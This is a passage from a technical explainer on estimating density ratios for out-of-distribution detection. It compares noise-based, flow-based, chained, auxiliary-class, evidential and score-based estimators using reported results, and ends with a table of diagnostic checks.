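The simplest remedy is to add the same random noise to both samples. Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to known images and outliers. Adding it only to the outliers would let the classifier recognise them by the noise. In their experiments, noise on both samples raised AUROC and made it much steadier over 1,000 training epochs.

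Noise helps most when a distribution is concentrated in a very small region. In the example of Rhodes and colleagues, noise of 0.1 reduces the KL divergence from 13 to 1.8 nats. At m = 6 it barely helps, because the equivalent distance falls from 6 to 5.97. But with noise, the classifier estimates the ratio of the blurred densities. In the Rhodes example, this ratio is about 10 at the narrow distribution's peak, instead of a million.

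A developer can also estimate the ratio in a learned feature space. Choi and colleagues first train a normalizing flow on both samples together to map them into a common normal distribution, and then train the classifier on the mapped samples. The map is invertible, so it leaves the true ratio unchanged. In a test on two-dimensional normal distributions with means (0, 0) and (3, 3), the ordinary classifier's estimates were noticeably inaccurate, and those based on a pretrained flow were much better. Training the same invertible network only to classify gave poor estimates, so the benefit seems to depend on fitting the density. The method therefore requires a generative model, which the classifier approach was meant to avoid.

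Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) object in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy using Multinomial Logistic Regression* that an invertible map can't bring two distributions closer together. At m = 6, for instance, the best classifier still misclassifies 3 of 2,000 points after any such map. The features may still make the ratio easier for a particular model to fit.

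Rhodes and colleagues instead split the ratio into smaller steps, using a chain of intermediate distributions:

p₁/p₀ = (p₁/q₁) · (q₁/q₂) · … · (q_J/p₀).

They create each intermediate sample from weighted sums of random pairs, with one example from each original sample. For the normal distributions at m = 6, suitable weights give five intermediate distributions with means of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a variance of 1. Neighbouring means are only one unit apart, so the best classifier misclassifies 31% of the points, and this overlap provides plenty of evidence about the ratio. The six log ratios are x − 5.5, x − 4.5 and so on down to x − 0.5, and they add up to the correct overall log ratio, 6x − 18.

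In the example with the narrow normal distribution, the chain gave a better estimate from 100 samples than a single classifier did from 100,000. However, each step is trained only on its two neighbouring samples, while the detector evaluates every step at the same input. Rhodes and colleagues point out this mismatch but did not find it harmful in their experiments, whereas Srivastava and colleagues did. In their one-dimensional example, each of four classifiers was accurate on its own training distribution but not on samples from the two original distributions, so the product of their ratios was wrong. A chain also requires several models or outputs, and a separate chain for every known class would multiply that number. The two-model design requires only one chain, between all known data and the outliers.

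Srivastava and colleagues keep the intermediate samples but train a single multinomial classifier, with one output for each distribution. The same conversion formula gives the log ratio as zₖ − z₀ plus the prior correction. The auxiliary samples only have to overlap with both distributions and don't need to form a chain.

At m = 6, an auxiliary normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 3 would place about 260 of 1,000 samples between 2 and 4, where the two original samples together have only about 45 points. The KL divergence from either original distribution to the auxiliary one is 1.2 nats, compared with 18 between the two originals. The classifier can therefore learn the log density ratio of each original to the auxiliary distribution, and subtracting one from the other cancels the auxiliary density.

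They tested the four approaches below on normal distributions with a known average log ratio, in nats.

| Test | True value | Binary classifier | Flow features | Chain | Auxiliary classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | 200 | 22 | 15 | 136 | 203 |
| 1 dimension, further apart | 356 | 20 | 14 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 dimensions | 100 | 29 | 14 | 34 | 120 |
| 320 dimensions | 240 | 25 | 11 | 100 | 217 |

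The auxiliary classes give by far the best estimates, although the test favours them somewhat because Srivastava and colleagues used a model with quadratic functions, which can represent the log ratio of normal distributions exactly. When they replaced the normal distributions with heavier-tailed ones, the estimates stayed within about 10% of the true values. Estimates at individual inputs can still be wrong even when the average is accurate.

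They give no bounds on the error, and they stress that the choice of auxiliary distribution strongly affects the result. A broad normal distribution works in one dimension, but it isn't obvious which distribution would cover the space between photographs of dogs and photographs of furniture. For images of handwritten characters, they made auxiliary samples by combining parts of different examples. A detector with an auxiliary class also has to exclude that class when it computes the probability that an input is known, because 1 − η₀ now includes the auxiliary class's probability.

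### Uncertainty-aware ratios for street scenes

In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) also try to make the ratio less extreme where training data are scarce. They look for unknown objects in street scenes, such as an animal or a box on the road. Their ratio is p_out/p_in, the inverse of r, so a high value indicates an outlier.

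They take features from DINOv2, a large image network whose weights they leave unchanged. The network divides an image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and represents each patch with 1,024 numbers. A small three-layer classifier then separates known features from outlier features. To create the outliers, they cut objects out of COCO photographs and paste them at random sizes and positions into Cityscapes street scenes.

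The classifier outputs two positive numbers, e₁ as evidence for an outlier and e₀ as evidence for a known object. An ordinary classifier would use e₁/e₀ as the odds. Hölle and colleagues add 1 to each number and treat the results as the parameters of a probability distribution over the outlier probability. The ratio of the means is

(e₁ + 1)/(e₀ + 1).

With evidence of 1,000 and 10, the new ratio is 91, close to the ordinary odds of 100. With evidence of 0.1 and 0.001, the ordinary odds are still 100, but the new ratio is only 1.1, so weak evidence gives a ratio near 1. A penalty on evidence for the wrong class, phased in over ten training epochs, makes the network less likely to output strong evidence without justification.

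They illustrate the effect with two normal distributions with means −0.4 and 0.4 and variance 1. Far from the data, for example at x = 6, an ordinary classifier remains confident while the new one becomes uncertain. But the true ratio of the two densities there is about 120, so high confidence is correct. The method deliberately gives up some accuracy in the ratio to p₀ because outliers on real roads may not follow p₀.

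On five benchmarks, the researchers compared the method with the same network trained using ordinary cross-entropy. FPR here is the share of known pixels flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of outlier pixels. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that are outliers, averaged over thresholds.

| Benchmark | FPR, cross-entropy | FPR, new method | Average precision, cross-entropy | Average precision, new method |
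|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly Track | 7.74% | 5.82% | 92.64% | 94.19% |
| Obstacle Track | 0.53% | 0.19% | 86.58% | 91.07% |
| Lost and Found | 6.63% | 1.20% | 73.67% | 80.90% |
| Road Anomaly | 5.90% | 4.81% | 91.26% | 92.95% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1.23% | 0.49% | 92.92% | 95.44% |
| Mean | 4.41% | 2.50% | 87.41% | 90.91% |

The new method is better on every benchmark. FPR falls most on Lost and Found, whose boxes and pallets are very different from the pasted COCO objects. This supports the idea that caution helps when the outlier sample is unrepresentative.

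Hölle and colleagues also claim the lowest average FPR among current methods, but they average over different benchmarks for different methods. The four figures they list for UNO, a competitor trained on more data, average 2.40%, not the 3.52% they print. Their method misses tyres and parts of trailers, because similar parts occur on known vehicles.

These results measure only the ranking of the ratios, not their size. Hölle and colleagues leave out the prior correction. Their training loss weights every pixel equally, so the correction depends on how much of the images the pasted objects cover. Anyone who wants to use the ratios with the cost rule would have to apply this correction and then test whether the penalty has distorted the ratios.

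### One-step estimation without a classifier

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation*, do without a classifier altogether. Their method, OS-DRE, extends the chain of intermediate distributions to a continuous path pₜ that runs from the outliers at t = 0 to the known data at t = 1. The log ratio is the total change in log density along the path:

log r(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂ₜ log pₜ(x) dt.

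A network learns the rate of change inside the integral, called the time score. For the normal distributions at m = 6, the path can be a normal distribution whose mean moves from 0 to 6. The time score is then 6(x − 6t), and its integral is again 6x − 18.

Earlier methods of this type, such as DRE-∞, compute the integral numerically, which requires running the network at many values of t. OS-DRE writes the time score as a sum of terms hₖ(x)gₖ(t). The network computes the coefficients hₖ(x) from the input, and the gₖ are bump-shaped functions of t whose integrals have exact formulas. The log ratio is the sum of the coefficients multiplied by these integrals, so one run of the network is enough. In the normal example, the functions 1 and t would be enough, with coefficients 6x and −36 and integrals 1 and ½. For images, Chen and colleagues use 400 bump functions.

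The OS-DRE experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the known images and 300,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images as the outlier sample. The path mixes known images with outliers and adds a little noise throughout, including at both ends, so this method also estimates a ratio of blurred densities. The test outliers were either "near" (the other CIFAR collection and TinyImageNet) or "far" (handwritten digits and house numbers).

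With CIFAR-10 as the known data, AUROC was 0.86 for near outliers and 0.92 for far ones. With CIFAR-100, it was only 0.61 for near outliers, so those remain hard to detect. Computing the scores took about 37 seconds, compared with 284 for DRE-∞.

Chen and colleagues also report that classifier-based estimators performed poorly. A logistic classifier had an AUROC of 0.53 on near outliers for CIFAR-10, hardly better than guessing. But in 2022, Zhang and colleagues' binary classifier reached 85.9% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, with an outlier sample from the same source. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues used a different network, trained it for 1,000 epochs, and didn't include TinyImageNet in their test. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the logistic classifier did poorly more because of how Chen and colleagues trained it than because of any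 limit of classifiers.

The evidence that OS-DRE handles a density chasm comes from normal distributions with known ratios. When the true average log ratio was 40 nats, the typical error was 1.5 nats with one kind of bump function and 21 nats with another. The error also varied with the number of functions, but not in a consistent way. At 30 nats, it was 0.03 with 300 functions and 0.39 with 400. Chen and colleagues advise choosing these settings on held-out data. For photographs, the true ratios are unknown and the two means are useless when the distributions are this far apart, so a developer would have to choose the settings by ranking or by training loss.

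### Finding the cause of a bad ratio

The table lists common signs on held-out data that the estimated ratios are wrong. The retraining test trains the classifier again on the same data from a different random starting point, which helps identify ratios that the data barely constrain.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio over outliers is C and mean inverse ratio over class k is 1/C | Wrong prior correction | Add up the loss weights by class and recompute ω₀/ωₖ |
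| Both means moderately below 1 | Log ratios too small, for example from label smoothing or a high temperature | Compare shares within groups of similar ratios |
| Both means well above 1 | Overconfident classifier | Fit a temperature on data with the training weights |
| Both means far below 1, with one or two inputs dominating each sum | Too little overlap to use the means | Compare shares only where ratios are moderate |
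| Almost no classification errors, but very large or small ratios | Density chasm | Retrain and compare the log ratios input by input |
| Both means near 1, but AUROC near 0.5 | Uninformative classifier | Compare the cross-entropy with that of constant outputs |
| Ratios level off at an upper limit | Label smoothing or known inputs among the outliers | Inspect the outliers with the highest ratios |
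| All checks passed, but new outliers accepted | Outlier sample doesn't cover them | Test on kinds of outlier left out of training |
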